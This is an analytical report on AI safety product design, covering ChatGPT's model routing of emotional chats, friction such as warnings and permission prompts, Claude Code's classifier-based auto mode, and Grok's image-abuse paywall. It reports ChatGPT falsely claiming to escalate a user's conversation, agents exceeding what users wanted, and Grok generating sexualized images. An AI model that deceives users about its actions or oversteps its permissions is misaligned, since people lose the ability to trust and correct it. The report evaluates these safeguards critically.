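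For people who missed GPT-4o's manner, OpenAI offered control over tone. It added presets such as "Friendly" and "Candid" in November 2025, and separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headings and emojis in December. The January announcement gave these controls as one reason why GPT-4o could now be retired. They are promising as a safety measure because they might give people the warmth they liked without the old model's tendency to flatter. But a preset changes only the new model's style, and the old model may also have differed in which details it picked up, what questions it asked and what it would write. A tone setting now lasts better than a choice of model in one respect, since it applies immediately to every conversation, old and new. But OpenAI can still withdraw it, as it did in March 2026 when it dropped the "Nerdy" style and moved the people who had chosen it to the default personality.

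### Better answers or lower costs?

A reasoning model uses more computing power than a fast one, so a router that sends easy questions to the fast model saves OpenAI money and gives users quicker answers. In August 2025, many users suspected that the router's real purpose was to save money. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported the suspicion and pointed to the cut in paying customers' quotas for reasoning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, by a columnist whose boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argued that nobody has an incentive to let a company pick a model for them, because platforms will "push us to the cheapest option whenever they can".

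OpenAI was certainly short of computing power. In posts quoted by Dataconomy, Altman promised to explain how the company would make "capacity tradeoffs" between ChatGPT and the API, existing and new users, and research and products. GPT-4.5 went only to Pro subscribers because, in Altman's words, "it costs a lot of GPUs" (the chips that run the models).

The rise in Altman's figures doesn't rule out the suspicion that the router was built to save money, because the figures are shares of users, while OpenAI's costs depend on messages. Suppose 100 Plus subscribers each send 20 messages a day. Before the change, 7 of them send everything to o3, for a total of 140 reasoning messages. Afterward, the router gives 24 of them 5 reasoning answers each, for a total of 120. The share of users who get reasoning more than triples, as it did in Altman's post, but the number of expensive messages falls.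 These message counts are invented, and the true number of reasoning messages may have risen a great deal. The example only shows that both sides could have been right. People who had never left GPT-4o got some reasoning for the first time, while people who had relied on o3 may have got less than before.

A company's wish to cut costs also doesn't predict whether it will want a router, since adding one may save money on heavy users of reasoning, while removing it saves money on free users who had barely used reasoning before. OpenAI did both within five months, and each time it could also point to a benefit for users, first simplicity and then speed.

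There were also technical arguments for routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that single models were plateauing and that routing lets a company keep using older models for facts that don't change. Jiaxuan You also suspected, but couldn't confirm, that GPT-5's router sometimes split one question between models and joined answers that contradicted each other. OpenAI later chose a different design. Its *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one model that gives Plus and Pro users both quick and slow answers, with a slider to set the effort. These users no longer have to worry that a quick answer comes from a weaker model, though OpenAI still spends less when they leave the slider low.

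Since August 2025, users have been able to hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model wrote an answer, but this label doesn't show why the router picked that model. They can run the question again with more reasoning and compare, but that tests only one answer at a time. Outsiders could judge the router if OpenAI took a random sample of the messages it had sent to the fast model, ran them through the reasoning model too, and published how often blind raters preferred the slower answer. If the two did equally well, the saving would not be making users' answers worse. If the slower answers were clearly better on medical or legal questions, users would have a real complaint, even if OpenAI had meant well when it designed the router.

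For free users in late 2026, the commercial interest is easier to see. OpenAI's picture of the "Think" button includes a box headed "Get smarter answers" that lets them turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to Plus.

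## Does friction change what people do?

Defaults steer people who don't change the preset option, while friction affects those who have already tried to choose something else. Browser makers, social networks and makers of coding tools have varied the amount of friction on a large scale, and some have published the results.

### Clicks, delays, prices and identity checks

An AI company that wants fewer people to use a risky model or feature can require extra clicks, a wait, payment, or proof of identity, and each of these deters different people.

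Extra clicks turn away people who don't much care about the option, and some who never find the button. Someone who badly wants it will click five times. A delay works against impulsive decisions because it gives an angry or frightened person time to calm down, but someone who has been planning for weeks can easily wait another hour.

A price screens out people who cannot pay or who think the option isn't worth the money, whether or not they mean harm. A fraudster who expects to earn the fee back may be more willing to pay it than a curious student. An identity check, such as the verification programs AI companies run for biology and security researchers, deters people who are afraid of being traced. But it also turns away honest people who lack documents or want privacy, and it lets through anyone with a convincing false identity.

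In the earlier example of people asking which household chemicals give off poisonous gas, a delay might help the person who is thinking of suicide, if the crisis passes in the meantime. It would only annoy the parent clearing out a cupboard. Having to show an identity card might put off the person who wants to hurt a neighbor, but it might also drive away the suicidal person, who may have turned to a chatbot because nobody else would know. A $20 fee would be most likely to deter whichever of the three had the least money, whatever their reason for asking.

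The four often occur together. A subscription, for example, costs money, takes several clicks to set up and leaves a payment record, so it can be hard to tell which of these changed people's behavior.

### Browser warnings

When a web browser suspects that a site is dangerous, it covers the page with a warning, and the user can turn back or click past it. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Some were about sites that spread malware or steal passwords, and these warnings were nearly always right. Firefox users clicked past 7% of the malware warnings and 9% of the password-theft warnings, compared with 23% and 18% for Chrome users. Users heeded most of these warnings, although security experts had long assumed that people ignore warnings.

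Users were less likely to heed warnings that the browser could not confirm their connection to a site was private. These "SSL warnings" are often false alarms, because many harmless sites are badly set up. Firefox users clicked past 33% of these warnings, and Chrome users clicked past 70%.

Getting past the SSL warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but Akhawe and Felt doubted that this explained why Firefox users got past it less often. Chrome required an extra click for the malware and password warnings, and its users still got past those more often. Among Firefox users who had made the first two clicks at an SSL warning, about 85% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see the warning, and then click as often as they have to.

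Part of the gap arose because Firefox remembered a site that the user had accepted, while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who turned back from one site and visited a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome for the same behavior.

Google researchers then showed Chrome users six versions of the warning, some with extra steps, and recorded 130,754 showings (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*). When Chrome used a version of Firefox's warning, the share of people who turned back rose from about 30% to 44%. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) puts the gain from extra steps at 2% to 15%, depending on how complicated each step is. Extra steps therefore deter some people, but not enough for a company to rely on them alone.

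Felt and colleagues got a much larger effect by redesigning the page. The old warning gave both choices equal prominence. The new one had a bright blue button for turning back, and the link to proceed was gray text that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". Chrome randomly assigned the designs to some users of its test versions. With the old warning, 31% turned back, compared with 58% with the new one. New wording in the old layout raised the figure by only about one percentage point, so the gain came from the layout. The new layout combined an extra click with a visual recommendation, and the experiment did not separate their effects. Since earlier hurdles had achieved 15% at most, the recommendation probably accounted for a good part of the gain.

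After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later. Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms, so these figures don't show how many people the warning protected. They also worried that some users had failed to find the hidden link and switched to another browser. They couldn't measure this, but they saw no complaints about it in Chrome's help forum.

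Most people who turned back probably did not understand the danger. In a separate survey, Felt and colleagues showed people the text of the new warning and asked whether ignoring it might let a hacker read their email or put malware on their computer. 49% correctly chose the email, about as many as would by guessing. For Chrome's old text, the figure was 38%.

An AI company could show a similar page to people who try to switch to a riskier model, with a bright button for staying on the recommended one. The browser results suggest that many would stay. But people who follow a colored button without knowing why would probably follow it just as readily if the company were using it to save money.

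### A pause before posting

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a six-week experiment on 219,052 Twitter users who tried to post a reply that a classifier flagged as offensive. Half of them saw their text again, with easy-to-find options to edit it, delete it or send it as it was. The other half posted without interruption. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

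Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and canceled 9%. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were milder than the original, 3 were harsher and 60 were just as offensive, often because the user had changed nothing of substance or had only put asterisks into a swear word.

Roughly one prompt in six therefore led to a canceled or milder reply. The number of offensive replies fell by less, from 6.20 to 5.80 per user, or 6.4%. Most offensive replies never met the conditions for a prompt, because Twitter showed each user at most two prompts a day, and the average user in the prompted group wrote only about two qualifying replies in six weeks. The prompt did not reduce the total number of replies people posted. It also seems to have had some effect on later behavior, since 4% fewer people in the prompted group went on to write a second qualifying reply, and 13% fewer wrote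 a fifth.

People canceled their replies after about 11% of first prompts, whether they saw only one prompt or went on to see five or more. Mild friction can therefore influence people who regularly do what it discourages, at least once.

Katsaros and colleagues designed the prompt for people in a "hot state", who write something in anger and regret it. This limits what an AI company can learn from their study. A user who sends a chatbot a furious message may be in such a state, and a pause might help. But someone who prefers a flattering model has usually preferred it calmly for weeks and will still prefer it after reading a prompt.

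### Prompts that people stop reading

On Twitter, people were most likely to cancel or revise a reply the first time they saw a prompt, and more likely to send their reply unchanged with each further prompt. This is *habituation*. People's response to something weakens as it recurs, so a person who has seen a prompt many times dismisses it without reading it.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation in browsers too. The most common SSL error caused 56% of Chrome's SSL warnings, and people clicked past it 82% of the time, often within two seconds. Expired security certificates caused 18% of the warnings. People took longer over those and clicked past 57% of them. The comparison is imperfect because people may have learned from experience that the common error was usually harmless. Chrome's redesigned warning, however, kept its effect for months, and most users saw no more than one a month.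 How often people see a warning seems to matter more than how long it has existed.

Coding agents interrupt users far more often. A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, where a bad command can delete work or leak passwords. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval before each command or change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

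Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were reading some of what they saw. To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

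The decline fits habituation, but that explains only part of the failure, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts. Some may not have recognized the danger. Others may not have cared, since they were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through. People guarding their own files may do better than 13.6%, though the drop over a session would still be worrying.

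Many users had also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks turned off. An earlier Anthropic study, summarized by The Decoder, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grew with experience.

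Anthropic responded by removing most of the friction. It introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 and made it the default on most personal and team plans in August. In this mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews risky actions. When it blocks one, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the job. The user hears about it only if Claude asks them, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had been given.

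The classifier is less reliable on subtler cases. In Anthropic's test, an early version missed 17% of 52 real incidents in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The company conceded that for someone who reads every prompt carefully, the change is "arguably a regression". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gets more work done. For most users, though, the relevant comparison is with how they actually handled the prompts, and the classifier did far better than they did.

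The company behind Cursor, another coding tool, came to the same view. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a classifier that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, so only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. Cursor made it the default for new users. Both companies now ask for the user's attention in only a few cases. If a confirmation box appeared every time someone picked a riskier model, users would probably click through it without reading, as they did with the old permission prompts. They might read one that appeared only when something in the conversation gave cause for concern.

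### Making every reply harder to get

Some researchers want more friction in chatbots, because people who get finished text from a short request may stop thinking for themselves. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions of a chatbot that put an obstacle into every exchange:

- *Think Multiplier* required a prompt of at least 20 words and answered with about half as many words as the user had written.
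- *User Echo* made users draft their own answer before they saw the model's.
- *Hold Reveal* blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at the corners of the keyboard.
- *Timer Lockout* showed the reply for 15 seconds at a time.
- *Less is More* gave one sentence per turn.
- *Elenchus*, named after Socrates' method of questioning, replied only with questions.

Each of 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, one with each of these versions, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. Afterward they did arithmetic for a few minutes to clear their short-term memory and then tried to recall what they had written.

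All six frictions gave people a stronger sense that the writing was theirs. On a five-point scale, the ordinary chatbot scored 2.0, Hold Reveal 3.0 and Elenchus about 4.3. Every friction except User Echo also helped people remember what they had written. They recalled 38% of what they wrote with the ordinary chatbot, 78% with Elenchus and 88% when they wrote alone. Chen and Gero suspect that User Echo didn't improve memory because people could still copy the polished text it returned once they had contributed an idea.

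A paragraph took a little over three minutes to write with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Every friction raised people's ratings of workload and frustration, and one participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Writing with each friction also took longer on average than writing without AI, so there is little reason to use the chatbot if the only aim is to finish a paragraph.

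Some people also got around the obstacles. One padded prompts with repeated letters to reach the required length, and another pasted the model's earlier replies back in. Whether a friction helped depended on what the person wanted at that moment. Elenchus helped people who had not yet made up their minds, but it irritated a participant who had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it.

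The study was small, each task took minutes, and nothing in it was dangerous. Participants had agreed to use all eight versions, so it also could not show whether friction would make people leave, the most likely response outside a laboratory, where a customer who finds a chatbot tiresome can open a competitor's. Chen and Gero lean toward frictions that people can turn on and off. That approach is better suited to people learning to write than to people in a crisis, who may be the least likely to turn friction on.

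### Reminders to take a break

Break reminders are the mildest friction in today's chatbots. OpenAI added them to ChatGPT in August 2025. During a long session, users see a small window suggesting a break, and they can dismiss it and keep chatting.

Some state laws require reminders. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for company and conversation. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours of continuing use that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users of all ages every three hours that they are not communicating with a human, but does not require them to suggest a break.

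Nobody appears to have published research measuring whether these reminders shorten conversations or leave people better off. OpenAI gave no results when it introduced its own. The case for them rests on research into other products. Chen and Gero cite studies in which goal reminders, time limits and lockouts reduced mindless scrolling on phones and social media but often annoyed people. But unlike a lockout, which stops someone from continuing, a break reminder takes one click to dismiss.

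The Twitter experiment suggests that a dismissible prompt can change a minority of decisions. Users are less likely to start ignoring a reminder that appears every three hours as quickly as they ignore a coding agent's more frequent prompts. But a three-hour interval is too long for the reminder to reach most people, and a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night might never see one. A company could measure the effect of its reminders by showing them to a random half of eligible users. It would need to record how soon users return as well as how long each session lasts, because someone might close the chat at midnight and reopen it ten minutes later.

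### Grok's paywall

In early January 2026, Elon Musk's social network X used price as a safety measure. Users had been asking Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok published the results as replies. The surge began on December 31. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made and estimated that about three million of the total were sexualized, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children, The Decoder reported.

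On January 9, after worldwide protests, Grok began showing non-subscribers a message that image generation was "currently limited to paying subscribers" (Nolan, 2026), with a link to subscribe. The restriction covered only requests made by replying to Grok on X. Anyone could still use Grok's website, its app and the "edit image" button on X for free, according to Gold in *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*.

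The paywall kept people out of the route it covered. *Grok Unleashed Updated*, by the European nonprofit AI Forensics, found that verified accounts, which come with a paid subscription, made 22% of Grok's images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If subscribers had continued at the same rate and nobody new had joined, the number of images on that route would have fallen by more than three quarters. But those shares do not show how many people subscribed to continue or moved to the free routes.

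The share of images showing people in minimal clothing also fell, from about half of AI Forensics' sample around the new year to less than 10% by January 13 and 14. The price is an unlikely cause, because it would have reduced the number of images of every kind, and there is no obvious reason why people who pay would be so much less interested in undressing strangers. AI Forensics attributes the drop to new safeguards, meaning that Grok had begun to refuse such requests from anyone.

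A better argument for the paywall is that it also served as an identity check. Figueiredo (2026), in *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users*, pointed out that only people who had given full account and payment details could now use the feature. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* adds that paying users are easier to hold to account and find it harder to come back after a ban. But traceability deters people only if they expect to be traced, and the subscribers who made 22% of the images before January 9 had already given their details. One target of the images told Nolan that many of the abusers were verified users and that the restriction was "not effective at all".

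On January 14 X announced technical measures to stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. These measures also left gaps. TechSpot (2026) relayed a report by The Verge that free accounts in Britain could still use Grok to undress real women in photos. Euronews (2026) reported a week later that Grok was still producing sexually explicit images. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes pictures far more explicit than those on X, with full nudity and sexual acts, from Grok's website and app, where the January 9 paywall had never applied.

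## Did moving emotional chats to another model make users safer?

Users can change a default or continue despite friction, but they have less control over safety routing, because the company replaces the model they chose. OpenAI began switching models in emotional ChatGPT conversations in September 2025. For the switch to make anyone safer, the router had to identify people in trouble among hundreds of millions of users, and the replacement model had to help them.

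### From "acute distress" to "emotional topics"

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon pass a conversation to a reasoning model, such as GPT-5 Thinking, when its system detected signs of acute distress. This would happen whichever model the person had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, it said, they had followed its safety rules more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate. It trains them with *deliberative alignment*, in which a model learns the safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. The announcement gave no start date and did not mention notifying users.

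On September 27, someone posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was sending messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and others found the same. The next day, Nick Turley confirmed the test in the statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and compared the system to the way ChatGPT already sent hard questions to reasoning models.

The Decoder noticed that the scope had grown. The September 2 announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley wrote of "sensitive and emotional topics". That covers far more conversations, including ones about non-emergencies such as a breakup or a quarrel with a boss.

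Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked also required users to trust what a chatbot told them about itself. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analyzed more than a million words from a case in May 2025, in which ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. When Brooks asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely said it was escalating the matter for review. OpenAI can make ChatGPT's answer about the active model more reliable by giving it the model's name, but users still had good reason to want a visible label.

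By November, some rerouted answers carried a label. During a question-and-answer session that OpenAI held on Reddit, users complained that they had picked GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and received answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", The Decoder reported. The label didn't include a reason for the switch.

### How the router worked

OpenAI has confirmed roughly how the router works. It checks the conversation as each message arrives. If it detects a sensitive topic, a different model writes that reply, and the router decides again at the next message. Suppose a subscriber has picked GPT-4o and is planning a dinner party. If the subscriber writes "I'm so tired of pretending I'm fine", GPT-5 might answer. If the next message is about dessert, GPT-4o would answer again.

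If the router relies on a classifier, as such systems usually do, lowering the threshold for flagging distress catches more people in danger but also flags more harmless messages. OpenAI has not published its threshold, its error rates or the share of messages it switched to another model.

On October 3, OpenAI changed where the router sent messages showing distress. It had updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's quick default model, and reported that the model now handled such messages as well as GPT-5 Thinking. If a user had selected "Auto" or a model without reasoning, the router would send these messages to GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI repeated this description later that month in *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025). Under this routing, anyone already using GPT-5 Instant would have stayed on it. The users who were still switched to a different model were mostly those who had deliberately chosen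 an older one.

Much of the rest comes from users. The most detailed account, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), by a user called Lex, examines 48 exchanges. The technical data that ChatGPT sent with its replies included a field showing that an "autoswitcher" was on and another naming gpt-5-chat-safety as the model that had answered. This is good evidence that the switches happened. Turley's statement also supports it, since he mentioned a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

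Lex's explanation for the switches is much less certain. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the selected model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for the chatbot, went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was policing affection toward the chatbot. But the two messages came at different points in a conversation, and the router may have reacted to what came before. Forty-eight exchanges between one person and a named persona also can't show how often the router flagged ordinary users.

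OpenAI may not have considered this kind of switch a mistake. Later that month, the company listed "emotional reliance" on ChatGPT among the problems it was working on, alongside suicide and psychosis. An affectionate message to a named persona contains no sign of distress, but a classifier designed to detect unhealthy attachment might flag it. Whether that counts as a false positive depends on what OpenAI wanted the router to detect, which the company had not fully explained.

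Users also found signs of another route, not mentioned in Turley's statement, to a model called "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to handle requests for something illegal. This route might explain why the label in November named a small *thinking* model, although OpenAI had said that emotional messages went to Instant. If so, some of the people who complained about emotional routing had run into a different safeguard. They reported switches after venting about work, writing romantic scenes, and describing violence in games of Dungeons & Dragons.

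In *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a Plus subscriber wrote that support staff had called the model switches part of a "safety routing" test. The subscriber suspected a bug. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off, and quoted one who called the model picker "basically UI theater".

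### Is it still running?

The routing of emotional chats has no clear end date. The most obvious candidate is December 11, 2025, when OpenAI removed automatic switching for free and Go users and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default, but OpenAI described this as an end to switching "for reasoning" and did not mention distress. By its own account, it had stopped needing a reasoning model for most emotional messages two months earlier, when it improved the default model. The routing also lost much of its purpose in February 2026, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which many of the users who complained had chosen.

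ChatGPT could still switch models for safety in September 2026, so some form of safety routing probably survives, but it is unclear whether it applies to emotional chats. OpenAI's guide to ChatGPT's models from late October 2026 describes switches at usage limits and extra checks on risky biology and cybersecurity requests, but doesn't mention routing emotional chats. Users still report unexplained switches. One wrote on OpenAI's forum about *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, but a fault could cause that as easily as a safety system.

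OpenAI's more recent work focuses on giving the model more context about the user's situation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation. Suppose someone writes on Monday about wanting to die, and on Tuesday opens a new chat to ask which household chemicals give off poisonous gas. A router that processed only Tuesday's chat would classify this as an ordinary safety question. A note from Monday would give the model a reason to withhold the details and ask how the person is doing. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

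### Rare cases and false alarms

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose that 0.15% of chats involve real distress, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 chats, it would correctly flag 135 of the 150 that involve real distress and wrongly flag about 999 others. Only about 12% of the flagged chats would involve real distress.

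The result depends heavily on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless chats that the classifier flags:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 chats | Share of flagged chats that are real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,993 | 3% |
| 1% | 999 | 12% |
| 0.5% | 499 | 21% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 93% |

Even if the classifier found all 150 people while still wrongly flagging 1% of the rest, real cases would only rise from 12% to 13% of the flagged chats.

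The 90% and the 1% are assumptions. The 0.15% resembles a figure that OpenAI published in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, but that figure is a share of users: OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. With at least 700 million weekly users, that is more than a million people. The estimate covers people who show these signs whatever the cause, so it doesn't establish The Decoder's claim that ChatGPT negatively affects well over a million people a week.

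The share of messages is more relevant because the router works message by message. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. With the same assumed error rates, only about 4% of flagged messages would be real cases. Adding its estimates for possible psychosis or mania (0.01% of messages) and heightened emotional attachment (0.03%) raises that to 7% or 8% at most, because some messages belong to more than one group. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, where it compared the task to testing for a rare disease and wrote that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the real cases.

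The false alarms would probably fall mostly on emotional chats, because a classifier that looks for distress may well flag sad fiction or complaints about work but is unlikely to flag a request for a soup recipe. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chats are emotional but harmless (another invented number), and all 999 false alarms fall among them, the classifier flags one in five of those chats. Someone who vents to ChatGPT every evening would then have a chat flagged more than once a week on average, even though the overall false alarm rate is 1%. The people who complained on Reddit could therefore have been describing their own experience accurately even if most users never noticed a switch.

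Many false alarms are acceptable if each one does little harm. Calling the police about every flagged chat would be indefensible when seven out of eight are harmless. Getting one reply from a more careful model does a user much less harm, as long as the reply is about as good.

The missed cases are harder to study because nobody outside OpenAI sees them. Tests of a related system, ChatGPT's parental alerts, give some cause for concern. For its October 2026 *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's. The testers received no alerts about those conversations. A router might still have caught them, because OpenAI has human reviewers check a case before it alerts a parent, and the failure may have come at that stage. Recognizing a problem also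 isn't enough by itself. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, whose delusions had gone on for nearly a month.

### Did the replacement model give better answers?

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut poor responses by 65% to 80%. These percentages are OpenAI's estimates, not the experts', and a poor response is one that fell short of the company's own written guidelines. OpenAI estimated that in recent real conversations, such responses had become about 65% less common on psychosis and mania, and about 80% less common on emotional reliance. It also estimated a 65% drop on suicide and self-harm, which it attributed to additional safeguards as well as the new model.

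All of these figures use the August 15 version of GPT-5 as the baseline, so they mostly show how much the default model had improved. People who always used the default got that improvement without a router. The figures don't measure the benefit of being moved by the router from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

The clinicians' ratings come closer to that. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. Compared with GPT-4o, the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer on emotional reliance and 39% fewer on other serious mental health problems. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so a 52% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 24% or from 10% to about 5%, and many more people would benefit in the first case.

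The clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of their ratings. Two people who each labeled half the answers as bad at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the ratings contain real information, but experts often differ about what a good answer is. Some of the group of 170 rated answers, while others wrote ideal responses or advised OpenAI on its approach. That was a sensible way to improve the model, but it makes the ratings less independent than those of clinicians outside the project.

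OpenAI's automated tests showed the largest gains. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of answers that AI graders judged acceptable rose from 27% to 93% on conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI had built these two tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which tends to exaggerate progress. A model's answers vary between attempts, so an unchanged model will usually do somewhat better when retested on cases it happened to fail. That can't account for most of the jump from 27% to 93%, but the 27% isn't a reliable measure of the old model's usual performance. After the update, the rate of made-up answers on a test of factual questions rose slightly, from 49% to 52%.

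The default ChatGPT model's low August score on hard cases involving signs of psychosis makes the original routing look reasonable. But the addendum has no scores for GPT-5 Thinking, the model OpenAI first said it would send those messages to.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), an outside check, compared GPT-4o with two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, each with ten user messages, covering panic attacks, grief, suicidal thoughts, romantic attachment to the chatbot and other situations. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

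| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was clearly better than GPT-4o at recognizing crises, but clearly worse at avoiding advice that should come from a doctor or therapist.

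Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In one conversation, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm gradually reveals acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, and the model missed the danger in two of its five attempts. GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In another conversation, a lonely retired person comes to depend on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score fell from perfect to 4.0 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's barely dropped.

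In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. When a user applied guilt and pressure to get medical advice, all three models gave in early. GPT-4o averaged 7.58, GPT-5-mini 6.46 and o4-mini 5.84. Both reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o, although OpenAI had expected reasoning models to resist manipulation better. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are small models, so GPT-5 Thinking might have done better.

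These results have several weaknesses. The first author founded the company that makes the scoring tool, and no human experts checked its scores. The user's messages followed a fixed script, so the test could not show whether an answer would upset or calm the person. With only five attempts per model, the differences within single conversations don't meet Keeman and Keeman's cutoff for comparing two models, although the overall differences do. The test also used GPT-5-mini, and OpenAI has not said that it routes emotional messages to that model.

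Still, OpenAI's clinicians found that GPT-4o did worse than a later model when someone was in danger, and so did Keeman and Keeman, using different methods. Moving suicidal users away from GPT-4o therefore probably improved the answers they got, on average. The evidence is weaker for someone having a panic attack, whose main risk may be bad advice.

### From better answers to safer people

A better answer helps only if it affects what the person does. Nobody appears to have published data on whether ChatGPT's routing reduced self-harm, led more people to call a crisis line or left users feeling better the next day. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had "improved by 50%", and that the notes in its safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Both figures come from internal tests of what the software wrote, so they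 don't measure what happened to users.

The earlier numbers give a rough idea of how much a router could do. Out of 100,000 chats, the classifier correctly flags 135 people in distress. If GPT-4o would have given 40% of them a poor answer, that makes 54 poor answers. If GPT-5 cuts that by 52%, as the clinicians found on hard cases about suicide, the switch prevents 28 of them. The router changes the model in 1,134 chats, or about 40 for each poor answer it prevents. That may be worthwhile, since one bad answer to a suicidal person could contribute to a death. But many people survive a bad answer, and some are not helped by a good one, so the number of people saved from harm would be smaller than 28 by an unknown amount.

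OpenAI could learn more than outsiders can. It described the router as a test, and during the rollout it could have compared users who already had the router with similar users who didn't have it yet. Because the second group would have received it later, the comparison wouldn't have permanently withheld a safeguard from anyone. OpenAI could have counted how many people in each group opened a link to a crisis line and invited them to answer a short survey a week later. Chat records alone would be a poor guide, because a person who stops writing may have gone to sleep, called a friend, opened another chatbot or died.

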